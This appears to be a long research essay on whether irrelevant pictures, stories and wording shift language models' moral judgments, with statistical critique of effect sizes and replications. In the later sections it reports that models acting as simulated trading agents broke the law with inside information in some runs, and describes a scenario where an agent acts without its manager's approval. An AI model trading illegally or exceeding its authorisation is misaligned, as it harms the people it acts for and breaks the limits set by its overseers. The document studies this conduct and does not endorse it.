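The evidence that pleasant distractors improve moral choices is much weaker. On clear-cut scenarios, pleasant text changed no model's score by more than about 1 point compared with neutral text. Shaw and colleagues attribute the small effect to training that had already brought the models' scores close to 100%. That explanation fits three of the models, but Llama scored only 75.7% with neutral text and slightly lower with pleasant text. The clearest improvement was on ambiguous scenarios, where pleasant text raised Qwen's score by 2.2 points.

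For GPT-4.1, the fall of 0.9 points on clear-cut scenarios is about equivalent to completely reversing its answer on six of the 687. On ambiguous scenarios, unpleasant text made no statistically significant difference compared with no text. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4.1's verdicts did not depend significantly on the kind of story.

Percentage points can understate a change near the top of the scale, though. The probability GPT-4.1 gave the rule-breaking act more than tripled, from 0.36% after neutral text to 1.25% after unpleasant text. For a company whose model makes millions of such choices, tripling a rare error could matter more than a 5-point change in a score that stayed near 50%. A tester should report the rate of rule-breaking under both conditions so that readers can calculate the difference or the ratio.

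### Who gets the blame

Shaw and colleagues conclude from the Reddit posts that unpleasant stories make models more disapproving of other people. Their evidence is that models more often gave the verdict that everyone is to blame, with a rise of as much as 9.5 points in Llama. Compared with neutral text, the rise was 5.5 points for Gemma, 4.8 for Llama, 1.7 for Qwen and 1.1 for GPT-4.1.

The other verdicts complicate this conclusion. The table counts posts where a model blamed only the narrator together with posts where it blamed everyone.

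| Model | No text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.4% | 10.5% | 20.4% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.6% | 60.1% | 64.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.4% | 24.5% | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.4% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

After unpleasant stories, Gemma blamed the post's narrator more often than after neutral ones, but Llama and Qwen blamed the narrator less often and the other person in the conflict more often. So the models share a small rise in one verdict, but they did not all become more disapproving of the narrator.

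The statistical test of these verdicts does not isolate pleasantness either, because one of the four conditions it compares has no text. The very low p-values for Llama and Qwen could come largely from the difference between having a story and not having one. Shaw and colleagues also used software to classify the moral values that the models mentioned in their explanations, such as fairness and loyalty. These values hardly changed, even though the verdicts did.

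### Very small p-values and ten pictures

Gemma's score was 1.4 points lower with unpleasant pictures than with neutral ones, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵. Shaw and colleagues used mixed models in which the scenario is the only random effect they describe, so the p-value accounts for the choice of scenarios but treats the pictures as fixed. The analysis shows that these ten unpleasant pictures had a different effect from these ten neutral ones, but it does not establish that unpleasant pictures in general lower Gemma's score.

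Whether the result extends to other pictures depends on how much scores vary between pictures of the same kind, as in the calculation with photographs of rubbish and walls. If the standard deviation were more than about 1.5 points, a difference of 1.4 points between two groups of ten pictures would no longer be statistically significant.

The larger effects of text are harder to attribute to a single unusual story. Qwen's average with ten unpleasant stories was 12.7 points below its average with neutral ones, a total shortfall of 127 points. A single story could lower the score by at most 98.8 points, so at least two must have contributed. GPT-4.1's total shortfall was only 9 points, which one unusual story could have produced. Scores for each story would show how many contributed to the effect.

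### How a significance filter inflates small effects

Published effects tend to be larger than the true ones, for two different reasons. One is random error. At the usual threshold, an estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose a photograph of rubbish truly lowers the score by 1 point and the standard error is also 1 point. The tester will get a significant result only if chance makes the estimate nearly twice the true effect or more.

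This happens 17% of the time, which is called the power of the test. When it does, the average estimate is about 2.5 points. A reader who sees only the significant results will think the effect is about two and a half times its true size, even if every tester was honest and made no mistakes. Greater precision removes the problem, as the table shows for the same true effect of 1 point.

| Standard error | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate |
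|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 17% | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 points | 52% | 1.4 points |
| 0.28 points | 94% | 1.03 points |

The last row shows the plan with 100 photographs of each kind. With ten of each, the standard error in the invented example was 0.89 points, so a statistically significant estimate would have been much larger than the true shift.

### How choosing the largest cell inflates true effects

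The second route to inflation needs no random error at all. Suppose a study covers 20 cells, where a cell is one combination of a model, a set of questions and a kind of input. The true shifts differ between cells, with an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3. If they follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 20 will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average:

2 + 1.87 × 3 = 7.6 points

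The shift of 7.6 is a correct measurement of that cell, and repeating the test there will give 7.6 again. It is misleading only as a description of how unrelated inputs generally affect language models, because the usual shift is 2.

Real studies have both problems at once. If an estimate has a standard error of SE, the best guess for a repeat of the same cell is:

average + [spread² / (spread² + SE²)] × (estimate − average)

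The spread is the standard deviation of the true shifts across cells, which is 3 here. The next table compares three levels of random error. A "new cell" is a combination of model, question set and input that was not in the study but comes from the same population.

| Standard error in each cell | Largest of 20 estimates | Same cell repeated | New cell, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.6 | 7.6 | 2 |
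| 1 point | 7.9 | 7.3 | 2 |
| 3 points | 9.9 | 6.0 | 2 |

The bottom row resembles a small experiment on people, where much of the largest effect disappears when someone repeats the experiment. The top two rows are closer to most tests of language models. A tester can collect thousands of answers from a model, so the largest estimate will barely shrink in an exact repeat. That makes the estimate look reliable, but it still overstates the effect under other conditions by more than 5 points.

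For language models, then, picking out the largest result is usually a bigger danger than random error, and it better explains the 30% in the abstract. Shaw and colleagues compared the effect of unpleasant text with that of no text in eight main combinations of model and scenario type. The falls were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.7, 2.5, 4.9, 11.9 and 29.7 points, so the abstract's figure is about 14 times the median. Running Llama-3.2-3B on the same prompts should produce a fall of nearly 30 points again, but that would be little evidence about other models.

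Random error becomes the bigger danger when the claim covers a whole class of inputs but the test includes only a few, because repeating the same inputs can't substitute for testing more of them. A tester who compares a handful of pictures and publishes only if the difference is statistically significant applies the same filter as a psychologist who studies 30 students and publishes only significant results.

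The simplest way to avoid the second kind of inflation is to report every cell. The abstract can then give the median, the range and the size of the difference from neutral text. In the example with 20 cells, an accurate summary would be an average of 2 points, with most cells between about −4 and 8.

### How much effects shrink in large replication projects

Large projects in research on people show how much published effects shrink when every result is reported. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials when available and registering each plan in advance. The original effects averaged 0.40 and the repeats 0.20, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. Of the 97 original studies that had reported a positive result, about 89 should have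 succeeded again if the original estimates had been accurate, but only 35 did.

The shrinkage was much greater in some areas than in others. In a leading journal of social psychology the average effect fell from 0.29 to 0.07, while in a journal on learning and memory it fell from 0.47 to 0.27. The Open Science Collaboration notes that cognitive psychologists more often test each person under every condition, which makes small samples more informative. Tests of language models normally use this design too, so the learning and memory journal, where effects shrank by more than 40%, may be the better guide.

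Combining many published studies does not solve the problem. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) compares meta-analyses, which average earlier studies, with preregistered repeats by many laboratories on 15 topics in psychology. The results differed significantly on 12 topics, and the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large on average. Three statistical corrections for bias made little difference.

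Kvarven and colleagues point to selective reporting and publication bias, but these may not be the whole explanation. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data under the most pessimistic assumption about journals. They excluded every significant result in the predicted direction, as if publication bias alone had put it there, and averaged the rest. Across the 13 meta-analyses that allowed this, the average effect fell from d = 0.39 to 0.17. In 62% of them, the average of the remaining results was still larger than the effect in the multi-laboratory repeat.

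Lewis and colleagues suggest that the true size of many effects varies with the details of the method. A researcher who wants to demonstrate an effect adjusts the materials to suit the local participants, whereas a large project usually gives everyone the same materials. Two of the researchers had repeated an experiment on how people learn categories. The original effect was d = 1.49, and their first repeat gave 0.17. After they removed several apparently minor differences from the original method, they got 0.71.

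This is the equivalent in human studies of choosing the largest cell. The original laboratory may have found a true effect under the conditions that favored it most, and other laboratories then found a smaller one under ordinary conditions. But adjusting the materials can also be a form of p-hacking, and the pessimistic calculation does not cover every kind of selection, because it assumes that journals select results only by statistical significance, not by effect size.

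Two other projects show that effects can shrink even when they replicate, and that shrinkage also occurs outside psychology. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports on repeats of 26 online experiments. Effects in the repeats averaged 45% of their original size, with an average of about 70% for the 14 that succeeded and about 3% for the 12 that failed. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, 94 of 97 positive results had a smaller effect when repeated, and the median effect fell from 2.96 to 0.43.

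Multiplying every published shift in a language model by a figure such as 45% would be a mistake, because these percentages mix random error, selective reporting and changes of setting in proportions that will differ for models. An exact repeat of a large test on a model with public parameters should show almost no shrinkage, but a repeat with new stories, new questions or another model could show a lot. As Llama's score shows, changing only the baseline can remove two thirds of an effect.

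### The parole judges

Some effects are so large that their size is a reason to doubt them. The best-known example is the "hungry judge" effect, reported in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). The study covered 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards, which worked in three sessions a day separated by two food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour was about 65% at the start of a session, fell to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers concluded that legally irrelevant factors can sway judges, and cautiously suggested mental fatigue as an explanation.

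Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converted the fall to a standardised effect size. If the rate of favourable decisions is taken as 5% for the last ruling, the odds fell from 65:35 to 5:95, a ratio of about 35, which corresponds to d = 1.96. In laboratory experiments, mental fatigue of this kind had an effect of at most about d = 0.25 after correction for publication bias, and a replication in 23 laboratories found d = 0.04.

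Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, compares this effect with the height difference between young Dutch men and women, which is also about d = 2. If hunger affected the mind that strongly, he writes, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". Nobody would schedule surgery just before lunch, and the effect would have been common knowledge long before anyone published it. The psychological effects that approach this size are close to true by definition, such as the finding that personalities are stable over time. Lakens concludes that readers should dismiss the finding about hunger unless its authors can explain how such a large effect is possible.

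This is a good argument against hunger as the cause, but the timetable may explain the drop in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a perfectly consistent judge who avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, about 13% of the cases the judge could still hear would be favourable. The simulation did not include hunger, yet its share of favourable rulings fell during a session about as steeply as the real one.

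The simulation shows only that scheduling could have produced the pattern. Danziger and colleagues maintain that the judges knew no details of the next case. When Glöckner removed the simulated judge's ability to anticipate long cases, the fall was only about 15%, and it came from the original analysis dropping the last cases of each session. Other critics interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they accounted for legal representation, but did not report whether it was as steep.

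Llama's 30-point fall is similar in that it does appear in the data, but the cause given in the headline is doubtful. Lakens's comparison with everyday life is harder to apply here, because people know roughly what hunger does to them, but nobody has comparable experience of what a story about a foul smell does to a model with 3 billion parameters. A fall this large is therefore quite possible in a small language model, even though it would be absurd in a judge.

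A tester can judge the size of a shift by comparing it with other shifts in the same test. In the invented example, running identical prompts twice changed the score by half a point, and adding a photograph of a plain wall lowered it by 3. Under the preregistered plan, a photograph that gives a good reason to choose the other act must lower the score by at least 10. If a photograph of rubbish lowered the score by 1 point more than the wall did, that would be a small effect. If it lowered the score by 30 points, and the good reason lowered it by only 12, the tester should look for a fault in the prompt or the scoring before publishing any claim about morals.

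## Repeating the test on other models and in other settings

A shift that passes every check so far has still been shown for only one model, one collection of photographs and one set of questions. Another team can repeat the test in several ways, and success supports a different conclusion in each case.

The easiest way to repeat the test is to rerun the same prompts on the same model. This can expose a coding error, a mislabelled condition or a chance result from sampling. But a rerun of a large test will usually reproduce the effect even if all of it comes from one odd photograph. The rerun also has to use the same settings as the original, including temperature. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), models acted as trading agents that could profit from illegal inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero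 and in 53.3% at a temperature of 0.6.

Repeating the test on the same model with new photographs and new questions is more informative. If the shift persists, it probably comes from something both sets of photographs share, such as unpleasantness. If it disappears, the original result depended on the particular photographs or questions used.

Repeating the test on another model shows how far the effect extends. A failure to replicate there doesn't refute the original finding, because the two models may differ, but it doesn't prove that they do. Suppose the preregistered test finds that photographs of rubbish lower the original model's score by 0.7 points more than photographs of clean streets do, and a later model's score by 0.2 points more. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.28, so only the first is statistically significant. These results don't show that the later model is immune.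 The difference between the models is 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.4 if the two errors are independent, so it could easily arise by chance. A tester who wants to claim that one model is steadier than another has to test that difference directly.

### Five prompting techniques in 2024

An early warning about repeating tests on language models came from research on reasoning, not values. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested five ways of wording prompts that earlier papers had reported affect how well models reason. They selected 750 error-free tasks by hand from five benchmarks and gave them to six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

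| Technique | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | No average change |
| Giving the model an expert role | Average gain of 1%, not significant |
| Adding an emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career" | Average gain of 1%, not significant |
| Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated | Average loss of 1% in both cases, not significant |
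| Repeating the task before the answer | Significant gain in the two Llama 3 models only |

The paper on emotional appeals claimed a relative improvement of 115% on one set of tasks. Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated this from the paper's results and found that the figure depended on picking the most successful appeal. Averaged over all the appeals, the improvement was 4.42% on those tasks and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. Quoting the largest single result from a study of values inflates the effect in the same way.

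The failed repeats do not show that every original result was wrong. Vaugrante and colleagues used new tasks and mostly newer models, some of which reason step by step without being asked. Their test could also miss small gains, because it treated answers with and without the technique as separate samples. If a model gets 80% of 750 tasks right, such a test would detect a true gain of 2.7 points only about a quarter of the time. That is the average gain originally reported for repeating the task. The large gains are harder to defend, because a test of this size would easily have detected the average improvement of about 36% that the original work on step-by-step prompts reported.

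### Six studies of values and choices

Nobody has yet run a comparable set of repeats to test whether task-irrelevant inputs shift the values a model expresses. The closest substitute is to compare studies that used different models, inputs and kinds of answer.

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed eight GPT models pleasant and unpleasant images before they chose between a risky stock and a safe bond. In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) showed six models pictures of kind or selfish people before they played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Libert and colleagues gave nine models control of a decision in simulated workplaces and varied the wording of the situation.

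| Study | Larger or newer models | Reasoning | Telling the model to ignore the input | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | No consistent pattern | Much smaller shift in the one model tested | Mixed results | Choices and verdicts |
| Saim and Jiang | Mostly smaller average shifts | Not tested | Not tested | Ratings |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | No clear test | Verdicts still changed with the format | Not tested | Verdicts and open advice |
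| Zheng | Smaller shifts in GPT-5 models | Not tested separately | Shift occurred despite the instruction | Investment choices |
| Ong | No clear test | Smaller shifts in two of three models | Clear reduction in one of six models | Moves in a game |
| Libert and colleagues | Very large swings in some of the newest models | Not tested | Not tested | Simulated actions |

Few of these inputs are clearly irrelevant. A narrator's remorse can be a reason to judge an act differently, and a picture of a selfish person might suggest how the other player will behave. Libert and colleagues added no extra input to the question. The table is therefore better evidence of how stable the models are in general than of how distractors affect them.

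### Larger and newer models

Saim and Jiang added emotional phrases to moral situations and conclude that more capable models are less susceptible to them. Their averages mostly support this. On the ETHICS claims, negative emotions lowered ratings by 1.30 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.42 for Llama-3.3-70B, and by 1.09 points for Qwen-3-8B and 0.10 for Qwen-3-30B.

An average can be small because a model's ratings hardly move, or because they move in both directions and cancel out. The standard deviations of the shifts help to separate these cases. The typical size of a shift, whatever its direction, is:

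√(average shift² + standard deviation²)

On the Social-Chem-101 situations, positive emotions typically moved the ratings of both Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-30B by 1.58 points, though less consistently upwards for the larger model. With negative emotions, the typical change was 2.00 points for the smaller Qwen model and 1.76 for the larger one, a much smaller improvement than the averages suggest. The larger Llama model's ratings did move less, by 1.21 points compared with 2.35 for the smaller one. GPT-5.1's ratings moved least, by about 0.83 points with either kind of emotion, though it had also chosen the emotions and written the altered situations. Some of this movement would probably have occurred without any emotion, because ratings can differ between runs.

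Zheng also found weaker effects in stronger models. Across all eight models, moving from the most negative to the most positive images raised the share of stock choices by about 17 percentage points, but the GPT-5 models shifted less than the older ones.

Shaw and colleagues compared small models within the same family and found no consistent effect of size. On clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered the score of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model by 13.7 points compared with neutral stories, and that of the 4-billion model by 2.1. In the other two families, the larger model's score fell more. The Llama scores fell by 4.0 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 at 3 billion, and the Qwen scores by 3.0 points at 1.7 billion and 12.7 at 4 billion. The smallest Gemma model, with fewer than 1 billion parameters, scored about 49% whatever the story, so it was effectively guessing and had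 no moral preference for the stories to change.

These results don't contradict the other two studies, because none of the models in this comparison had more than 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, which is far larger, had the smallest fall of the four main models on clear-cut scenarios. Shaw and colleagues also asked whether 500 everyday acts were wrong. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones raised the probability of "It's wrong" by about 15 points in Gemma-3-4B and 16 in Qwen3-4B. In GPT-4.1 they lowered it by 2.7 points, so the claim that unpleasant text makes models more disapproving doesn't hold for that model.

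Newer models can still be sensitive to wording. Libert and colleagues tested nine models on three situations, including one in which an agent monitoring a chemical leak had to decide whether to intervene without its manager's approval. They wrote five versions of each situation, intended to be morally equivalent, and ran each version 100 times. At one level of severity in one situation, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action under test differed by 99 percentage points between wordings. The largest difference was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and 46 for Mistral Large, the steadiest of the nine by this measure.

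Each of those figures is the largest of 15 ranges, one for each level of each situation, so they overstate how much rewording usually matters. They also measure the effect of rewording only if the five wordings are truly equivalent. Rewording had a much smaller effect on the medical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used. But a gap of 99 points with 100 runs on each side is too large to be sampling noise.

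A model can be much more sensitive to one kind of irrelevant input than to another. In Ong's experiment, pictures of selfish people raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's betrayal rate by about 5 points compared with pictures of kind people. The rate rose far more, from 38% to 96%, when the payoff table showed mutual cooperation in red and mutual betrayal in green instead of the other way round. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more sensitive to the pictures, which shifted its rate by about 5 points, than to the colours, which shifted it by less than half a point. The colour test used only one pair of tables, and a model might reasonably read green as a recommendation. Even so, the results suggest that a single score for "susceptibility" would be misleading.

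### Reasoning before the answer

Writing out its reasoning may help a model identify an input as irrelevant to the question. In the test by Shaw and colleagues, on 50 clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant stories lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 11.3 points compared with neutral ones when the model answered directly, but by only 1.2 points when it reasoned first. That is a reduction of about 90%, though this result comes from one small model and a small sample.

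Ong found something similar in two of the three models he asked to think step by step. The difference in results between selfish and kind pictures shrank from 8.3 to 2.2 points in Qwen 2.5 VL and from 9.5 to 0.7 in Pixtral-12B. The pictures had not affected the third model, Llama 3.2, in the first place.

With kind pictures, Qwen 2.5 VL also betrayed the other player more often when it reasoned (57% of rounds) than when it answered directly (30%). That difference is several times larger than the effect of the pictures. The prompt told the model to consider the other player's mind and plan ahead, which may have pushed it towards the strategic answer. Someone who turns on reasoning to make a model's values more stable may therefore also change which values it expresses, and should measure both effects.

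The Reddit study is less encouraging. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 1,200 posts, most of them edited, to four reasoning models and changed the format of the question. The models changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. The researchers regard this as comparable to the 22 to 28% they found for ordinary models, but that range comes from only the 100 unedited posts. On all 1,200 posts, the ordinary models' verdicts agreed between structured formats 67.6% of the time, which implies that about 32% changed. The reasoning models may therefore have been somewhat steadier, although the 19.4% and 32% figures may not cover exactly the same pairs of formats.

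This experiment tested changes in format, not unrelated inputs. A model could ignore a remark about the weather and still give a different verdict when the position of the instructions changes.

Verdicts were less consistent across formats when the models re-examined their conclusions while reasoning. The verdicts agreed in 37.9% of cases where the models did this in every format, compared with 76.2% where they never did. This is probably because difficult dilemmas prompt more checking. When one model re-examined its verdict on a post, the others usually did too.

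Reasoning could even make some inputs more influential, because it gives the model a chance to connect them with the question. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that the mechanisms that make models more rational also make them more sensitive to induced emotions. The study induced those emotions by telling models what they were feeling or by altering their internal activity, so it did not test distractors. Still, the result is a reason to check each kind of input separately before relying on reasoning to reduce its effect.

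### Instructions to ignore the input

Instructing a model to ignore the input takes less compute than having it reason, but is less reliable. The result from Shaw and colleagues, like the headline figure, depends on the baseline. The table shows by how many points unpleasant stories lowered the score on clear-cut scenarios, with and without an instruction to disregard morally irrelevant context.

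| Model | Fall from no story, without instruction | Fall from no story, with instruction | Fall from neutral story, without instruction | Fall from neutral story, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7 | 31.1 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9 | 1.8 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The instruction removed most of the effect in Qwen and increased it in Gemma. In Llama, it slightly reduced the effect of unpleasantness but not the much larger effect of having a story at all. Shaw and colleagues infer that the biases are "deeply embedded", which fits the results for Llama but not for Qwen.

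When Ong added the words "Ignoring the image" to the prompt, the effect of the pictures shrank in all five models that had shown one, but the reduction was statistically significant only in GPT-4o, where the effect fell from 1.2 to 0.3 points. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pictures had a significant effect without the instruction (p = 0.02) but not with it (p = 0.31). That difference in significance doesn't establish that the instruction reduced the effect, and the direct test of the reduction gave p = 0.12. The instruction may well have helped a little in most models, but 30 pictures of each kind were too few to confirm it.

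Zheng told the models in every trial that the image was unrelated to the investment and that they should not base their decision on it. Their choices shifted anyway, so such a warning is not enough to remove the effect. The warning may still have reduced the effect, but the main experiment had no trials without it for comparison.

A company could try an instruction first, since adding one takes almost no effort. It would have to test the instruction on its own model, because the same instruction can improve one model's results and worsen another's.

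### Open answers and actions

There is some evidence that shifts occur in free text, because Llama's political scores shifted in D'Avenia and Basile's study even though it answered in its own words. Shifts that occurred only when a model had to reply with a single letter would matter mainly to people who design tests.

Open answers are harder to score, which can hide a small shift. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models respond freely to Reddit posts, 21% of the replies to unedited posts gave no verdict. Two people who classified a sample of replies agreed on the exact verdict only 66% of the time, and on whether the narrator was to blame 89% of the time. That much disagreement could easily hide an effect of 1 or 2 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also did not separately estimate how much an irrelevant sentence changes open advice.

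An input can shift one kind of answer from a model while leaving another nearly unchanged. Zheng's images changed which investment the models chose but hardly affected the probabilities they stated. The moral values named in the explanations that Shaw and colleagues collected were similarly steady. A tester who collected only stated probabilities or only explanations would have reported that the inputs made no difference.

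The closest evidence on actions comes from the trading scenario that Libert and colleagues adapted. They changed incidental details, such as the name of the company, the manager or the traded stock, and ran each version 300 times. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trading ranged from 0% with some company names to 88.7% with other variants. Across the four models that ever traded illegally, changing names had weak to moderate effects and changing the wording had strong ones. Rates from repeated runs of an unchanged prompt differed by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

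Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never traded illegally in 27,000 altered trials. They may have a stable aversion to insider trading, or they may have learned in training to recognise this scenario, which had been public since 2023 or 2024. Libert and colleagues wrote three new situations partly because of this possibility. Rewording those situations can change what newer models do, but nobody has run the matching experiment in which an agent comes across an unrelated unpleasant picture and then has to act.

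### Independent repeats and the newest models

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2026 found no independent repeat of any of these six studies, and no test of unrelated inputs on a model released in the second half of 2026. Stronger models have come out since the newest ones in the six studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so how the strongest current models respond is an open question.

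Some existing studies come close to repeating earlier ones. D'Avenia and Basile reused the musical genres from the study by Kovač and colleagues, with new models, a different questionnaire and open answers. *Memory & Generative AI*, Zheng's slides for an earlier version of the investment study, gives a shift of 17.7 points, close to the later 16.8, but both figures come from the same researcher. Yoshida, Sakajo and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models* that images moved models' answers in the intended direction on two language tasks. Because several teams have found that images can influence answers to a separate question, the whole phenomenon is unlikely to be one team's mistake. However, each team chose its own inputs and measures, and a team that found nothing may not have published.

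The study by Shaw and colleagues would be a good one to repeat first, because they released their data and code and ran the three smaller models on two consumer graphics cards. Another team could cheaply rerun the original prompts, then draw new stories from the same psychological database, and then give both sets to a current model.

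## Finding out why an unrelated input changes the answer

A tester can establish a shift, such as the 0.7-point effect of rubbish in the invented example, without explaining it. But a tester who knows the mechanism, the process that links the photograph to the answer, can predict which other inputs will lower the score. If those predictions are correct, the original finding becomes more credible.

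A successful prediction supports a proposed mechanism more strongly if the prediction was risky, meaning that it would probably have failed if the mechanism were wrong. Suppose a mechanism has a 50% chance of being right and, if it is right, will produce a certain result 90% of the time. If the result would occur 80% of the time even if the mechanism were wrong, observing it raises the probability that the mechanism is right from 50% to only 53%. If the result would otherwise occur 10% of the time, observing it raises that probability to 90%. Predicting that other unpleasant photographs will lower the score is safe, because almost any explanation implies this, but predicting that a cheerful story containing the word "rubbish" will also lower it is risky.

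*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) distinguishes confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis that a theory implies, from discovery-oriented research, which searches many hypotheses for effects that would support a theory. Explaining a shift after seeing it is discovery-oriented research. The explanation does not deserve much confidence until it correctly predicts a new result.

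### Stocks, bonds and memories

The investment study by Zheng is one of the most detailed attempts to explain a shift. It adapts a 2011 experiment on people by Kuhnen and Knutson. In each round, a model chooses between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either pays $10 or loses $10. The stock is equally likely to be good, paying $10 in 75% of rounds, or bad, paying $10 in 25%. It stays good or bad for six rounds, and the model sees the stock's result after each round, whichever option it chose.

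The probability that the stock is good therefore has a correct value, which follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the stock has paid $10 in k of n rounds, the formula is:

probability that the stock is good = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

After two gains and one loss, the probability p that the stock is good is 75%. The stock's average payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which is more than the bond's $3 only when p is above 80%, so a model that maximizes average payoff should still choose the bond.

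Zheng gave this task to eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and collected 4,800 decisions. Before each decision, Zheng showed the model one of 691 pictures from Google Images, ranging from a marriage proposal to a murder scene. Ten volunteers had rated how pleasant each picture was. The instructions said the pictures had no connection to the investment. After its choice, the model received the stock's result, then gave the probability that the stock was good and its confidence in that estimate.

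Zheng divided the pictures into ten groups by pleasantness. Each step up in pleasantness raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The headline figure of 16.8 points is ten times this, but only nine steps separate the lowest group from the highest, so the estimated difference between them is 15.1 points. In the raw averages, the share of stock choices rose from just under 40% to about 52%.

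The stated probabilities changed by about 0.03 points per step, which is indistinguishable from zero, and stayed close to the correct values. Zheng concludes that the pictures affected how the models turned their beliefs into choices, but not the beliefs themselves.

The order of the questions explains part of this contrast. The choice came soon after the picture, while the probability question came after the stock's result. When Zheng moved the probability question to just after the picture, more pleasant pictures raised the stated probability by a statistically significant 0.38 points per step. That is still much less than the effect on choices.

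The models also chose the stock far more often than their stated probabilities justified, even when Zheng removed the pictures. So the pictures can help explain why choices varied from round to round, but not why the models chose the stock too often overall.

Choices may have shifted more than probability estimates because some choices were close to a tie, whereas a model could work out the probability from the results it had seen. The pictures' effect was nearly three times as large when the model's confidence was in the lowest quarter (2.96 points per step, compared with 1.08).

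### More than a picture

For each picture, Zheng asked the model, "What past events or memories does this picture bring to mind?" The model's answer stayed in the conversation when it made its choice. In one example, a picture of a joyful man in front of a pile of money led a model to write about strong past gains in Apple's shares, and it then chose the stock. The model had therefore written a passage about successful investing before it chose, and that passage is hard to call irrelevant to the choice.

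Zheng started a new conversation after every six rounds. Earlier pictures and recollections stayed in the conversation until then, so by the sixth round it contained six of each.

Pictures about subjects other than money also had an effect. It was 1.9 points per step for pictures of sport, compared with 2.2 for pictures of financial markets. Zheng describes the financial pictures as having the strongest effect, but the figure for pictures about terrorism was higher, at 3.1, based on only 332 decisions. For pictures of the weather, the effect was 0.7, which was not significant at the usual threshold.

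The study therefore shows that a picture combined with a written recollection can change a later choice. Zheng did not test pictures without the recollection task, so the result may not apply when a model is shown a photograph of rubbish but does not describe it.

### Whether the recollections caused the choices

Zheng proposes that each picture brings up related memories, whose tone then influences the choice. To test this, he used software to score how positive each recollection was. Pleasant pictures led to more positive recollections. Among conversations with the same picture, the model was more likely to choose the stock after a more positive recollection. Once Zheng accounted for the recollection's tone, the link between the picture's pleasantness and the choice was no longer statistically significant.

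This pattern fits the proposal but does not prove it, because Zheng measured the tone of the recollections rather than assigning it. Something else could have affected both the recollection and the choice. For example, a run of gains earlier in the conversation might make a model both write more cheerfully and choose the stock. Zheng adjusted for earlier payoffs, stated probabilities and confidence, but such adjustments are rarely perfect.

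The recollection could also be a by-product. Perhaps the model processes the picture as cheerful, and this independently affects what it writes and what it chooses. The recollection would then predict the choice without influencing it. It might predict the choice better than the volunteers' ratings do, because it reflects how that model processed the picture on that occasion. This alone could make the direct link between the picture and the choice seem to disappear.

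Even if the link is causal, it may not account for the whole effect. Each step in pleasantness raised the recollection score by about 0.23, and each point on that score went with a 4-point rise in stock choices for the same picture. Multiplying these over ten steps gives about 9 points, out of a total effect of 16.8.

Zheng's training experiment provides better causal evidence, because he controlled the text. He fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o mini on invented financial news or restaurant reviews, either positive or negative. The copy trained on positive news chose the stock 59% of the time, and the one trained on negative news 34%. For restaurant reviews, the figures were 51% and 42%. The tone of unrelated training text can therefore affect later choices, though Zheng trained only one copy for each kind of text. But fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so the result does not show that a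 recollection in the conversation has the same effect.

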